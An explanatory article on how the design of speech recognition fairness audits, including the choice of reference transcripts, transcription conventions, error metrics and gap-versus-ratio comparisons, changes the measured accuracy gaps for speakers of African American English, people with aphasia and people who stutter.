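# How audit design changes measured fairness in speech recognition: reference transcripts, cleaning, segmentation, speaker groups and matching

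## What a speech recognition fairness audit does

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns speech into written text. People use it to caption videos, take dictation, give spoken commands to phones and cars, and draft notes of meetings and medical appointments. It makes more mistakes for some people than for others. In a fairness audit of ASR, researchers run one or more systems on recordings of people from different groups, such as speakers of two dialects or people with and without a language disorder. They then count the errors for each group and compare them.

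To count a speech recognizer's errors, an audit needs a correct transcript of each recording, which a person has to type. Careful transcribers disagree about whether to include an "um" or a half-finished word. The auditors must also decide where each piece of audio begins and ends, whether "gonna" and "going to" count as the same, who belongs to which group, and which other differences between the groups to even out before comparing them. Some of these decisions change both groups' error counts equally, but others change one group's count more, and then part of the measured difference comes from the audit rather than from the software.

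### From recording to comparison

The usual audit procedure is fairly settled. *Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes it in order to criticise it, and the same team published a revised version, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (2026). Including preparation, the procedure has eight steps: obtain speech, cut it into segments, obtain reference transcripts, run the systems, clean the reference transcripts and the systems' output, align the two and count the errors, average the results, and compare the groups.

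Auditors rarely need to record anyone, because they can use archives that linguists or clinicians built for other purposes, such as interviews about life in a town or sessions in which patients describe a picture. These recordings run for many minutes and usually include an interviewer's voice, so the auditor cuts out snippets, each of which the system transcribes and the auditor scores as a unit. Each snippet needs a reference transcript, a human-made text that the auditor compares with the system's output to identify errors. Technical papers often call it the ground truth. The transcript normally comes with the archive and reflects the habits of whoever typed it.

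The settings used to run the systems can also affect the results. Mei and colleagues tested commercial services on people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. In a first trial, Microsoft's default model stopped transcribing during the long pauses typical of aphasic speech, so they switched to a Microsoft model built for continuous speech. Had they kept the default, every word after such a pause would have counted as an error, and nearly all of those errors would have been in the aphasia group. They also collected the transcripts for both groups from each service on a single day. Otherwise, an update to a service between runs could have been mistaken for a difference between groups.

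Next, a program cleans the reference and the system's output by the same rules, for example by converting capitals to lowercase and removing punctuation, so that "Okay." and "okay" match. A second program aligns the two texts word by word and counts the differences. The auditor then combines the counts from all of a group's snippets into one figure, either by pooling the words or by averaging the snippets' scores. Finally, the auditor compares the groups' figures, often after matching the groups on characteristics such as age and gender.

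### Word error rate

The standard score is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words in the reference transcript. S counts substitutions, where the output has a different word from the reference. D counts deletions, where the output is missing a reference word, and I counts insertions, where the output has an extra word. A WER of 0 means the output matches the reference exactly. Changing the reference can change the denominator, N, as well as the error counts in the numerator.

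A real error shows the counting. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, print an output of Whisper-large-v3, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, for a speaker with an Indian accent. Lined up with its reference, it looks like this:

| Reference | perhaps | you | should | just | grow | – | sea | – | monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
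| Output | perhaps | we | should | just | go | and | see | what | happens |
| Error | | S | | | S | I | S | I | S |

The reference has seven words, and the alignment has four substitutions, two insertions and no deletions, so the WER is 6/7, or about 0.86. One could place the insertions elsewhere, for instance by pairing "sea" with "and" and treating "see" as the extra word, but the total would still be six errors.

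The program has to find the smallest possible total, since a clumsy alignment would inflate the score. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021), in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, identify the quantity as the Levenshtein distance, a measure of how many edits separate two sequences. Let E(i, j) be the fewest changes that separate the first i words of the reference from the first j words of the output. If one side is empty, the answer is the length of the other: E(i, 0) = i and E(0, j) = j. Every other value is the smallest of these:

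- E(i−1, j) + 1, which adds a deletion
- E(i, j−1) + 1, which adds an insertion
- E(i−1, j−1) + c, where c is 0 if the two current words are the same and 1 if they are not

The program fills in a table of these values from top left to bottom right, and the last cell holds S + D + I.

WER cannot fall below 0, but it has no upper limit. If a system returns nothing, every reference word counts as a deletion and the WER is exactly 1. A system that produces too much text can have a WER above 1. Another of the Whisper outputs in the same paper reads "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of", against a ten-word reference about a man named Boyd. None of the twelve output words match the reference, so there are ten substitutions and two insertions, giving a WER of 1.2. A few such outputs can dominate a group's average. Ginjala and colleagues measured a WER of 19.0% for Whisper-large-v3 on 511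 Indian-accented utterances, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.5% to 43.5%. They attribute the wide interval to occasional runaway text.

WER also gives every error the same weight, whether or not it changes the meaning. Semantic metrics estimate how much the output differs in meaning from the reference, but researchers rarely use them. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) gives examples from a passage that many speakers read aloud. Writing "this store" for "the store" adds as much to the WER as writing "plastic snack" for "plastic snake". EmbER, a metric that gives less weight to substitutions between words of similar meaning, counts the "snack" error ten times as much as the "this" error. Cheng and colleagues also surveyed 305 recent conference papers on ASR and found that 86.6% reported WER and 180 reported no other metric. Research on audit design therefore relies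 almost entirely on WER.

WER weights every word error equally, which can hide a difference between groups. Mei and colleagues checked by hand for hallucinations, meaning text in the output with no basis in the recording, and confirmed them in 56 of Whisper's transcripts. Speakers with aphasia accounted for 53 of the 56, though they supplied only 70% of the snippets. This imbalance is suggestive rather than exact, because the team inspected only the 1,198 snippets with the most extreme scores, and a group with more errors of every kind will be over-represented among them. Still, a sentence that a patient never spoke can do more damage in a medical record than several dropped articles, but WER reflects only the number of words in it.

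### Gap and ratio

An audit can compare two groups' WERs by their gap or their ratio. The gap is one group's WER minus the other's, in percentage points, and the ratio is one WER divided by the other. The gap and the ratio can move in opposite directions, though people tend to treat them as equivalent.

Ginjala and colleagues tested nine models on Fair-Speech, a Meta dataset in which people in the United States read prompted sentences aloud and report their own ethnicity. An older model, wav2vec2-large, had a WER of 41.6% for Black speakers and 26.3% for white speakers. A newer model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a WER of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers.

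| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-large | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 points | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.03 |

From the older model to the newer one, the gap shrank by almost two thirds while the ratio nearly doubled. Black speakers' WER fell by 33 percentage points and white speakers' by 23 or 24, which narrowed the gap. But the ratio rose because Black speakers' WER fell by a smaller share of its starting value, 80% compared with 89% for white speakers. An auditor could therefore report the same change as a large gain or a large loss in fairness, depending on the measure used.

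Whether the gap or the ratio between two groups' WERs matters more depends on the use. The gap is the natural measure for a person correcting transcripts. In a 1,000-word transcript, they would have about 57 more errors to fix for a Black speaker than for a white speaker under the newer model, and 153 more under the older one. The ratio describes how unevenly the remaining errors fall, and it does not shrink merely because everyone's errors have become rarer. Ginjala and colleagues prefer a ratio for that reason, but they also recommend publishing each group's WER beside it. That seems right, since a reader can calculate both the gap and the ratio from the WERs.

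The two measures also respond differently to faults in the audit. Suppose a scoring flaw adds five percentage points of false errors to both groups' WERs under the newer model, raising them to 13.5% and 7.8%. The gap is still 5.7 points, but the ratio drops from 3.03 to 1.73. A flaw that affects both groups equally can therefore make a system look much fairer by the ratio without changing the gap.

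### Two audits

Much of what researchers know about audit design comes from two studies that described their procedures in detail and published their code.

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The interviews with Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) and covered Princeville in North Carolina, Rochester in New York, and Washington, DC. People interviewed for CORAAL speak, to varying degrees, African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many but not all African Americans speak. The interviews with white speakers came from a similar collection, Voices of California, and covered Sacramento and Humboldt County. Both collections included transcripts by human experts,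 which the study used as references.

The team took snippets of 5 to 50 seconds from these interviews, using only stretches in which the interviewee alone spoke. They matched the snippets on the speaker's age and gender and on duration, which left 2,141 snippets from 73 Black speakers and 2,141 from 42 white speakers, 19.8 hours in all. The average WER across the five services was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, a gap of 16 points and a ratio of about 1.8. Microsoft had the lowest error rates, at 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers, and Apple had the highest, at 0.45 and 0.23. The gap was 12 points for Microsoft and 22 for Apple, but the ratios were close, at 1.8 and about 2.0.

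Average error rates understate how often a transcript is unusable, which can be taken to mean a WER above 0.5. Koenecke and colleagues found that 23% of snippets from Black speakers exceeded that threshold, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers.

The measurements in Koenecke and colleagues' study are now out of date, because the journal received the paper in October 2019 and the companies have rebuilt their systems since. But Mei and colleagues still followed its procedure as the standard way to run an audit, and they trace the text-cleaning package that OpenAI released with Whisper to the rules that Koenecke and colleagues wrote.

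Mei and colleagues used recordings from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews in which people with aphasia, and control speakers without it, retell stories and describe pictures. They cut the interviews at the interviewer's turns, so each snippet holds everything a participant said between two questions. This gave 6,185 snippets, 4,342 from 321 speakers with aphasia and 1,843 from 216 control speakers. The six services came from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Rev AI. All six had a higher WER for speakers with aphasia than for controls, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Rev AI had the lowest error rates, at 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for controls, and Microsoft had the highest, at 17% and 9%. Mei and colleagues got similar results on a smaller sample matched on age, gender, education, race and other factors.

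The 2026 version keeps the sample and these headline results but changes the average length of a control speaker's snippet from 56.9 seconds to 71.1 seconds, the figure that the 2025 version gives as the standard deviation. This looks like a copying error, because control speakers said about 100 words per snippet, and an average of 71 seconds would mean that people without a language disorder spoke remarkably slowly.

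Mei and colleagues collected all their transcripts in the first two weeks of October 2023, and they note that Google has since replaced the model they tested with two successors.

WERs from two audits are comparable only if both audits made the same decisions. Speakers with aphasia had a WER of 12% to 17% in the later audit, and white speakers without any reported disorder had 19% in the earlier one, but this doesn't show that aphasic speech is easier to transcribe. The later audit tested systems that were about four years newer on a different kind of recording, and the two teams cleaned their texts by different rules. When averaging, Koenecke and colleagues gave each snippet equal weight, while Mei and colleagues pooled all the words in a group. When Mei and colleagues switched to equal weights, their error rates rose by 4 to 9 points without any change in the software.

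### How large the gaps are now

In the more recent Fair-Speech results, Black speakers had the highest WER of any ethnic group in all nine models that Ginjala and colleagues tested. Excluding wav2vec2-large, which had high error rates for every group, the gap between Black and white speakers ranged from 0.8 percentage points (Whisper-large-v3) to 8.1 (Whisper-small). The confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped only for Whisper-large-v3, which had a WER of 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers. Even for that model, the choice of comparison group matters, because its WER for Asian speakers was 3.3%, about 7 points lower than for Black speakers.

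The speakers read prompts, and read speech is easier to recognise than free conversation, so the smaller gaps do not show how much the systems have improved since the 2020 audit. All nine models have openly available weights, and the leading commercial services may do better or worse. The confidence intervals come from resampling utterances, but utterances by the same person tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty about the groups is probably somewhat larger than the intervals.

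Audits find similar but larger gaps between accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. In each dataset they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The gap, averaged over the systems, ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented readings from *The Little Prince*. Picking the worst-served accent guarantees a large gap, and the averages include systems that few people would now choose. The trend over time is more informative. The gap showed a statistically significant decline in only two of the eight datasets, and in one of those it had begun to widen again with the latest releases.

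In the most recent study of AAE, *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) tested five models on 10,036 utterances from CORAAL. They looked at two features of the dialect, the reduction of consonant clusters ("tes'" for "test") and the omission of "is" or "are" ("She happy"). Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but they did not consistently reduce the extra errors that went with either feature. The sample had no white speakers, so the study cannot measure a gap between groups, but it does give a reason to doubt that scale alone will close one.

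## Transcription conventions and the size of the gap

All the error rates above depend on reference transcripts, and the auditors usually had only one for each recording. Different instructions to the transcribers would have changed those transcripts and the error rates, and possibly the gap.

### One sentence in three conventions

A transcription convention is a set of rules for writing speech down. The two most common are verbatim and non-verbatim. *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues, 2024) quotes the style guide of Rev, a company that sells human and machine transcripts. For a verbatim transcript, Rev's transcribers type "exactly what you hear", including fillers such as "um", stutters, repetitions and a listener's interjections. For a non-verbatim transcript, they edit lightly to make the text easier to read.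 Other researchers call the non-verbatim version "clean", "intended" or "semantic".

Lawyers often want a transcript that is only partly cleaned. *Beyond Single Ground Truth* (Choi, Teleki and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal convention that keeps hedges and exact phrasing, since "I think" and "I know" are different evidence. The convention tidies slips that do not affect the meaning, such as "I was go– going".

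Suppose a witness hesitates over an answer. The three conventions might give these transcripts:

| Convention | Transcript | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Um, I th- I think he, he was sort of go- going to the store. | 15 |
| Legal | Um, I think he was sort of going to the store. | 11 |
| Non-verbatim | I think he was going to the store. | 8 |

The legal convention is the least clearly defined. In Choi and colleagues' full paper, transcribers drop false starts within a word, but the extended abstract of the same work, *Beyond Single Ground Truth* (2026), lists false starts among the features transcribers preserve.

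A person who heard every word correctly could have typed any of the three versions, and a speech recogniser could also output any of them. A system that outputs the verbatim version has a WER of 0 against the verbatim reference. Against the non-verbatim reference, its seven extra words count as insertions, giving a WER of 7/8, or 0.88. A system that outputs the non-verbatim version has seven deletions against the verbatim reference, giving a WER of 7/15, or 0.47. The same seven words raise the WER more against the non-verbatim reference because it is shorter.

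The penalty grows with the amount of disfluency, meaning fillers, word fragments, repetitions and restarts. If a speaker adds d disfluent words to every 100 others, a flawless verbatim system has a WER of d/100 on non-verbatim references, and a flawless non-verbatim system has a WER of d/(100 + d) on verbatim ones. If d is 5 for one group and 20 for another, the verbatim system's error rates are 5% and 20%, a gap of 15 points, and the non-verbatim system's are 4.8% and 16.7%, a gap of about 12 points. Both gaps are zero with matching references, so an audit with mismatched references could measure a large gap even if the system made no transcription errors for either group.

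In real recordings, the gap between conventions depends on the kind of speech. In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) compared verbatim and non-verbatim transcripts that shared every content word. The WER between the two was 3.7% on TED-LIUM, a collection of TED talks, and 12.1% on AMI, a collection of meetings. Whisper's WER on the talks was 5.7% or 7.3%, depending only on which transcript was the reference.

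Wagner and colleagues attribute about 60% of Whisper's WER on the meetings to a mismatch of style rather than to lost information. That share is best read as an upper limit, because they count only intended words missing from the output as lost information and assign all other errors to style, so a word that Whisper made up would count as a difference of style.

### Convention, mistake or mishearing

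Two transcripts can differ for reasons other than convention. Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, use "style" only for choices between reasonable ways of writing the same sound. They distinguish these choices from errors, such as typos, and from disagreements over what the speaker said.

The distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply to a finished transcript. Suppose a speaker of AAE says "She happy" and a transcriber types "She's happy". If the transcriber was told to use standard grammar, the added verb follows a convention. If the transcriber was told to type the exact words and added the verb out of habit, it is a mistake. If the transcriber believed there was a faint "s" on the recording, it is a disagreement over what was heard. All three cases produce the same text, so a program that compares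 transcripts cannot distinguish them.

Transcribers with linguistic training still disagree. Heuser and colleagues describe a forensic experiment in which eight of them transcribed the same recording. They differed in which speech they left out, where they ended one speaker's turn, which of two similar-sounding words they heard, and which words they chose.

### Ten hours of African American English

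Heuser and colleagues compared six transcripts of each of 27 CORAAL recordings, about ten hours of AAE in total. Four of the six were made by people. One came from the linguists who built CORAAL, who had corrected each file in several stages. Two came from Rev, and for one of these the researchers entered "Other African American" as the accent, hoping to reach transcribers who knew the variety. The fourth came from another company, Amberscript. The two machine transcripts came from Rev's own recogniser and Whisper large-v2.

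To compare two human transcripts, the team treated one as the reference and scored the other as if a machine had produced it. The WERs ranged from about 10% to 20%. The two Rev versions differed least, and CORAAL's and Amberscript's differed most. The team had ordered verbatim transcripts from both companies, so even transcribers with the same nominal convention produced quite different texts. The choice of human reference changed the two recognisers' WERs by about 5 percentage points, and both did worst against Amberscript's version.

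The researchers then wrote automatic tests for three categories of difference:

- Verbatim features: one transcript has a filler, repetition or restart that the other omits or writes differently, such as "uh" for "um".
- Grammar: one transcript has an AAE form and the other has the standard American form. The team had 17 tests of this kind.
- Reductions: one transcript has a short form and the other the full form, such as "gonna" and "going to", or "she'll" and "she will".

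Verbatim features accounted for the most differences, followed by grammar, while reductions accounted for very few. But McNamara and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, report that the three categories together covered just under 30% of all the differences between pairs of transcripts. The rest could be style choices that the tests did not cover, mishearings or other mistakes, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole 10% to 20% to convention.

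Grammar matters more to an audit of AAE than its second place suggests, because speakers of every variety hesitate, but only some use grammar that a transcriber might "correct". Rev's guide tells transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", which Heuser and colleagues point out is ambiguous for AAE. A transcriber who learned at school that "She happy" is ungrammatical may add the verb, while one who knows the variety may regard the omission as part of what the speaker said.

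The choice can also make the measured gap misleading. Suppose an AAE speaker says "She happy" and the system outputs "She is happy". The output has one insertion error if the reference keeps the AAE form, but none if the reference uses standard grammar. Standardising the references could thus lower the error rate for AAE speakers, and narrow the gap, by hiding a change the system made to their words. The effect may not be small, since Mojarad and Tang found that utterances with an omitted "is" or "are" had WERs about 10 to 14 points higher than comparable utterances without the omission. One inserted verb would add about that much to an utterance of seven to ten words, although their estimate covers errors of every kind.

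None of this shows how much of the gap between Black and white speakers is due to convention. Heuser and colleagues studied only AAE speech and had no white comparison group. White speakers' transcripts might vary just as much, in which case changing the convention would change both groups' error rates but not the gap between them. Choi and colleagues nonetheless cite the study as showing that transcription style, and not the modelling of sound, causes substantial measured disparities for AAE speakers. To establish that, researchers would need to transcribe both groups' speech using the same set of conventions.

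Audits that do include both groups are often weak in a different way, because each group's recordings come with their own transcripts. If the transcribers of Koenecke and colleagues' two collections had different habits, that may account for some of the gap. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024), which also compares CORAAL with a separate collection, names transcription practice as a possible contributor to its error rates but does not estimate how much it contributes.

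Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, compared transcripts of Black English and Standard American English from private services of the kind that American courts and lawyers rely on. Both human and AI transcripts contained more mistakes for Black English, and the mistakes often changed the meaning in legally relevant ways. The study examined mistakes, so it doesn't establish what effect transcription conventions have.

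### Rankings that reverse

Speech recognisers follow their own transcription conventions, which are mostly undeclared. When Mei and colleagues tested six commercial services in 2023, most removed fillers automatically, but Amazon's did not. Amazon's also kept word fragments, which most of the others dropped, and OpenAI's sometimes removed repeated words. Any single convention for the reference transcripts would have matched some services better than others.

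A system may not follow one transcription convention consistently. Wagner and colleagues trained versions of Whisper on different mixtures of verbatim and non-verbatim transcripts. When verbatim transcripts made up between 15% and 85% of the training data, the models wrote out some disfluencies and skipped others, and users could not control which. OpenAI trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts in mixed styles, so its output probably has the same inconsistency.

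The choice of reference transcript can reverse a ranking of systems. McNamara and colleagues obtained verbatim and non-verbatim transcripts of 16 hours of podcasts and scored each system's output against both. Rev's service lets the user choose a verbatim or non-verbatim mode.

| System | WER on verbatim references | WER on non-verbatim references |
|---|---|---|
| Rev AI, verbatim mode | 8.0% | 12.3% |
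| OpenAI | 11.2% | 9.6% |
| Rev AI, non-verbatim mode | 12.5% | 7.1% |

Switching from verbatim to non-verbatim references reverses the ranking of the three systems. When McNamara and colleagues scored only the stretches where the two human transcripts agreed, the three WERs were almost equal, at 4.3% to 4.4%. On these podcasts, the apparent differences in accuracy therefore came almost entirely from the systems' transcription styles.

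Stuttered speech gives a similar result across a wider range of software. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 openly available models on 3,430 samples from interviews with people who stutter. NVIDIA's Canary model ranked first on non-verbatim references, with a WER of 13.9%, and second on verbatim references, with 22.0%. Another NVIDIA model ranked fifth on non-verbatim references, with 27.4%, and first on verbatim references, with 17.2%. The weakest models ranked at the bottom on both.

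The likely reason is that Canary predicts each word partly from the words it has already written, which favours a fluent sentence over a literal record of repeated syllables. The other model uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which depends more directly on the sound at each moment, so its transcripts keep more of the repetitions. Toyin and colleagues saw the same tendency among several NVIDIA models trained on the same data, which makes a difference in training data a less likely explanation. They did not test fluent speakers, so their figures cannot show what happens to a gap between groups.

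Even people reading from a script add enough words to change the scores. Cheng and colleagues asked whether dictation software should reproduce the script or what the reader said, and scored it against both. In quiet English recordings, every system in its default verbatim setting had a WER 2.2 to 4.0 points lower against what the reader said than against the script. With Gemini's "Smart" setting, which leaves out repeats and self-corrections, the WER was 0.8 points higher against what the reader said, although the confidence interval (−0.1 to 1.6 points) includes zero.

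### When one group is more disfluent

Changing the transcription convention should affect the gap most when one group has many more disfluencies than the other, as with stuttered and fluent speech. In *J-j-j-just Stutter*, Sridhar and Wu (2025) tested two versions of Whisper on 2,621 three-second clips from podcasts, 542 of them fluent and the rest stuttered. Sridhar, who stutters, transcribed every clip both verbatim and without the disfluencies.

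| Model | Fluent clips | Stuttered clips, verbatim references | Stuttered clips, non-verbatim references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 23.4% | 43.5% | 48.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.0% | 41.4% | 42.0% |

For version 2, the gap between stuttered and fluent clips was 20.1 points on verbatim references and 25.5 on non-verbatim ones. For version 3, the gaps were 18.4 and 19.0, so the convention made little difference. But the convention did affect the apparent progress between versions, with the gap narrowing by 1.7 points on verbatim references and 6.5 on non-verbatim ones.

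In an example from Sridhar and Wu that helps explain the difference, a speaker repeated the first sound of "just", which version 2 transcribed as "So, j-j-j-j-j-just" and version 3 as "so just". Version 3 also hallucinated far less, but that should have lowered its WER on both kinds of reference, so at least part of its extra gain on non-verbatim references looks like a change in transcription style. The clips were so short that even fluent speech had a WER of 23%, so the exact figures may not apply to longer recordings.

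The most detailed evidence on how transcription conventions affect the gap comes from Choi and colleagues, who used just under nine hours of AphasiaBank recordings from 59 speakers. Twenty-nine were control speakers and 30 had aphasia, 18 of them a fluent type and 12 a non-fluent type, in which speech flows less easily. Rev's professional transcribers produced verbatim, non-verbatim and legal references for the same audio. The researchers scored seven systems against all three references: two versions of Rev AI in five configurations overall, Whisper-large-v3, and CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper trained to preserve disfluencies.

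Across all speakers, version 2 of Rev AI in verbatim mode had a WER of 9.8% on verbatim references, 10.5% on legal ones and 17.4% on non-verbatim ones. In non-verbatim mode, its WERs on the same references were 16.2%, 11.5% and 9.0%. As with the podcasts, the mode that matched the reference did better. The pattern was less clear for CrisperWhisper, which had its lowest WER, 26.2%, on the legal references and about 30% on the other two.

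The error rates of the separate groups moved by different amounts. These are the figures for Rev AI version 2 in verbatim mode:

| Group | Verbatim references | Non-verbatim references | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.03% | 8.76% | 4.73 points |
| Fluent aphasia | 14.95% | 26.06% | 11.11 points |
| Non-fluent aphasia | 17.53% | 30.44% | 12.91 points |

The gap between non-fluent and control speakers is thus 13.50 points on verbatim references and 21.68 on non-verbatim ones. It is 60% larger with the same audio and the same output. Choi and colleagues, who argue that holding everyone to one convention does speakers with aphasia an injustice, published this gap for all five Rev AI configurations, in percentage points:

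| Rev AI configuration | Verbatim references | Non-verbatim references | Legal references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2, verbatim | 13.50 | 21.68 | 13.89 |
| Version 2, non-verbatim | 19.84 | 10.72 | 11.27 |
| Version 3, verbatim | 16.75 | 20.75 | 17.13 |
| Version 3, non-verbatim | 23.60 | 13.84 | 16.74 |
| Version 3, legal | 21.93 | 15.26 | 14.45 |

Version 2 in verbatim mode has the smallest gap of the five on verbatim references and the largest on non-verbatim ones, so an auditor would rank it as the fairest or the least fair depending on which references they used. Version 2 in non-verbatim mode ranks in the middle on verbatim references but has the smallest gap on non-verbatim and legal references. Both verbatim configurations have larger gaps on non-verbatim references than on verbatim ones, and the reverse is true of both non-verbatim configurations.

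The counts of each type of error explain the pattern. When version 2 ran in verbatim mode, insertions were 2.2% of the words in the verbatim references but 12.3% of those in the non-verbatim references, because the system transcribed fillers and repetitions that the non-verbatim references omitted. Deletions and substitutions were both slightly lower against the non-verbatim references. In non-verbatim mode, deletions rose from 2.4% on non-verbatim references to 11.3% on verbatim ones, because the system left out words that the verbatim references contained.

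Choi and colleagues give these counts only for the whole sample, so the effect on each group has to be inferred. Aphasic speech contains more fillers, false starts and repairs, each of which can become an insertion or a deletion when the conventions don't match. Speakers with aphasia should therefore receive more of these extra errors than control speakers, and the group figures are consistent with this.

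The gap between the groups can grow while the ratio of their WERs falls. For version 2 in verbatim mode, non-fluent speakers' WER is about 4.3 times control speakers' WER on verbatim references (17.53% against 4.03%) and about 3.5 times on non-verbatim references (30.44% against 8.76%). The gap is 8 points larger on non-verbatim references, but the ratio is smaller because control speakers' WER more than doubles while non-fluent speakers' WER rises by about three quarters. In non-verbatim mode, the ratio barely changes, although the gap is almost twice as large on verbatim references. Choi and colleagues' figures imply WERs of 15.30% for non-fluent speakers and 4.58% for control speakers on non-verbatim references, a ratio of 3.3, compared with 3.4 on verbatim references.

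Mismatched conventions account for only part of the gap. When version 2 ran in the mode that matched the reference, non-fluent speakers' WER was still 13.50 points higher than control speakers' in verbatim mode and 10.72 points higher in non-verbatim mode. The mismatch added another 8 or 9 points, between a third and a half of the total gap in the mismatched results. Those results alone would overstate how much worse the software recognises aphasic speech, but the difference is not small in any cell of the table.

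The non-fluent group has only 12 people and 2.3 hours of audio, so one or two speakers with unusual speech could noticeably shift its error rate. Choi and colleagues report no confidence intervals and leave bootstrapping (estimating uncertainty by resampling the data) to future work. The change in the gap is probably more reliable than the gap itself because it compares the same speakers and output under different references, but the size of that change could still differ in another sample.

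The results for version 3 are also inconsistent. Weighting control speakers and speakers with aphasia about equally reproduces version 2's overall WERs from its group error rates. The same weights would give version 3 in verbatim mode an overall WER of about 14% on verbatim references, but Choi and colleagues report 10.6%. For version 3 in legal mode, the table lists a gap of 15.26 points on non-verbatim references, but other figures in the paper imply 13.08. The reversal does not depend on version 3, because it also occurs between the two modes of version 2.

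Rev's involvement is another reason for caution. One author works at Rev AI, Choi did part of the research during an internship there, and the company's transcribers wrote all three sets of references. Heuser and colleagues, whose team also included Rev staff, found that Rev's recogniser and Rev's human transcripts resembled each other more than the other versions did. They attribute this to the recogniser having been trained on transcripts from the same pool of transcribers. Comparisons between Rev AI and Whisper on these references therefore probably favour Rev. The evidence that the gap depends on the transcription convention comes from comparisons between two modes of the same Rev system, which this advantage affects less.

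## Mistakes in the reference transcript

Transcribers also mishear words, skip them or type the wrong ones, which is wrong under any transcription convention. If a speaker says "shop" and the system outputs "shop", but the reference has "ship", the scoring program counts a substitution even though the system was right. Such mistakes raise both groups' WERs and leave the gap roughly unchanged if they are equally common in both groups' references, but they change the gap if they are more common in one group's.

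### How mistakes move the gap

A system's true WER, w, is its WER against a perfect transcript. If the reference has r mistakes per word and the system gets right every word that the transcriber got wrong, its measured WER is about w + r. The measured WER gap between two groups whose references have a and b mistakes per word is therefore off by about a − b.

Suppose a system's true WER is 8% for group A and 6% for group B, a gap of 2 points, and the reference transcripts are wrong on 5% of words for group A and 2% for group B. The measured WERs are then close to 13% and 8%, a gap of 5 points, 3 of which come from transcribers' mistakes.

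Simple addition assumes that the transcriber and the system get different words wrong. When both get the same word wrong in different ways, the program counts one error instead of two. If the mistakes occurred at random, this would happen on about 0.4% of group A's words and 0.1% of group B's, and the measured WERs would be 12.6% and 7.9%. In real recordings, both are likely to get a mumbled word wrong, so the overlap is probably larger and the bias smaller. Addition also assumes that the transcriber's mistakes barely change the number of words in the reference, since skipping words would shrink the denominator of the WER.

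The bias can also run the other way. A system that learned from transcripts with similar mistakes may repeat the transcriber's wrong word, and the program then finds a match and counts nothing. Let s be the share of the reference's mistakes that the system repeats. For a given true WER, each repeated mistake takes two errors off the count: the false error disappears, and one of the system's real errors goes unnoticed. Leaving aside words that both get wrong in different ways, the measured WER is

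w + r(1 − 2s)

In the example, this gives:

| Share of mistakes repeated | Group A | Group B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 8% | 5 points |
| Half | 8% | 6% | 2 points |
| All | 3% | 4% | −1 point |

If the system repeats half of the mistakes in the reference transcript, the two effects cancel. If it repeats all of them, its measured error rate is too low for both groups, and group A appears better served even though the system actually makes more errors for that group. The share of mistakes repeated can also differ between groups, for instance if a developer trained the system on the archive that supplied one group's recordings but not the other's.

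### Whose speech transcribers get wrong

The best-known evidence that transcribers err more on some varieties comes from American courts, where the court reporter's transcript becomes the official record. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested court reporters in Philadelphia on AAE. Jones and Kalbfeld describe the design in a blog post with the same title. The 27 reporters made up a third of the city's official pool. Nine native speakers of AAE, from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City, each recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. The sentences contained grammatical features of the dialect, such as habitual "be" ("It be that way sometimes") and stressed "been", which places an event well in the past. The reporters heard each sentence twice, followed by ten seconds of silence. They had to transcribe the sentence and paraphrase it in "classroom English".

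The 27 court reporters transcribed 82.9% of the words and 59.5% of the sentences correctly. In 31% of the sentences, their mistakes changed who was involved, what happened, or when or where it happened. Court reporters must be certified at 95% or 98% accuracy, depending on the certifying organisation, but none of the 27 reached 95% on this test. One typed "He's bindling me" for "He don't eat meat". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that another heard "That cop partner been got transferred" and wrote that a partner called Ben had been transferred. The reporters' paraphrases were less accurate than their transcripts, though the blog post gives inconsistent figures for them, 33% correct in one place and 77% wrong in another.

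The 17% figure is unsuitable for the formula as the error rate of AAE references, because the sentences were dense with dialect features and came without context, whereas an auditor's transcriber can replay a recording and hear what was said before and after. The experiment also included no sentences in standard English, so it cannot be used to estimate a − b. The certification standard is a poor substitute for that comparison, because the certifying tests rely mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges. For private transcription services, Walker's comparison with Standard American English supports the direction of the difference but not its size.

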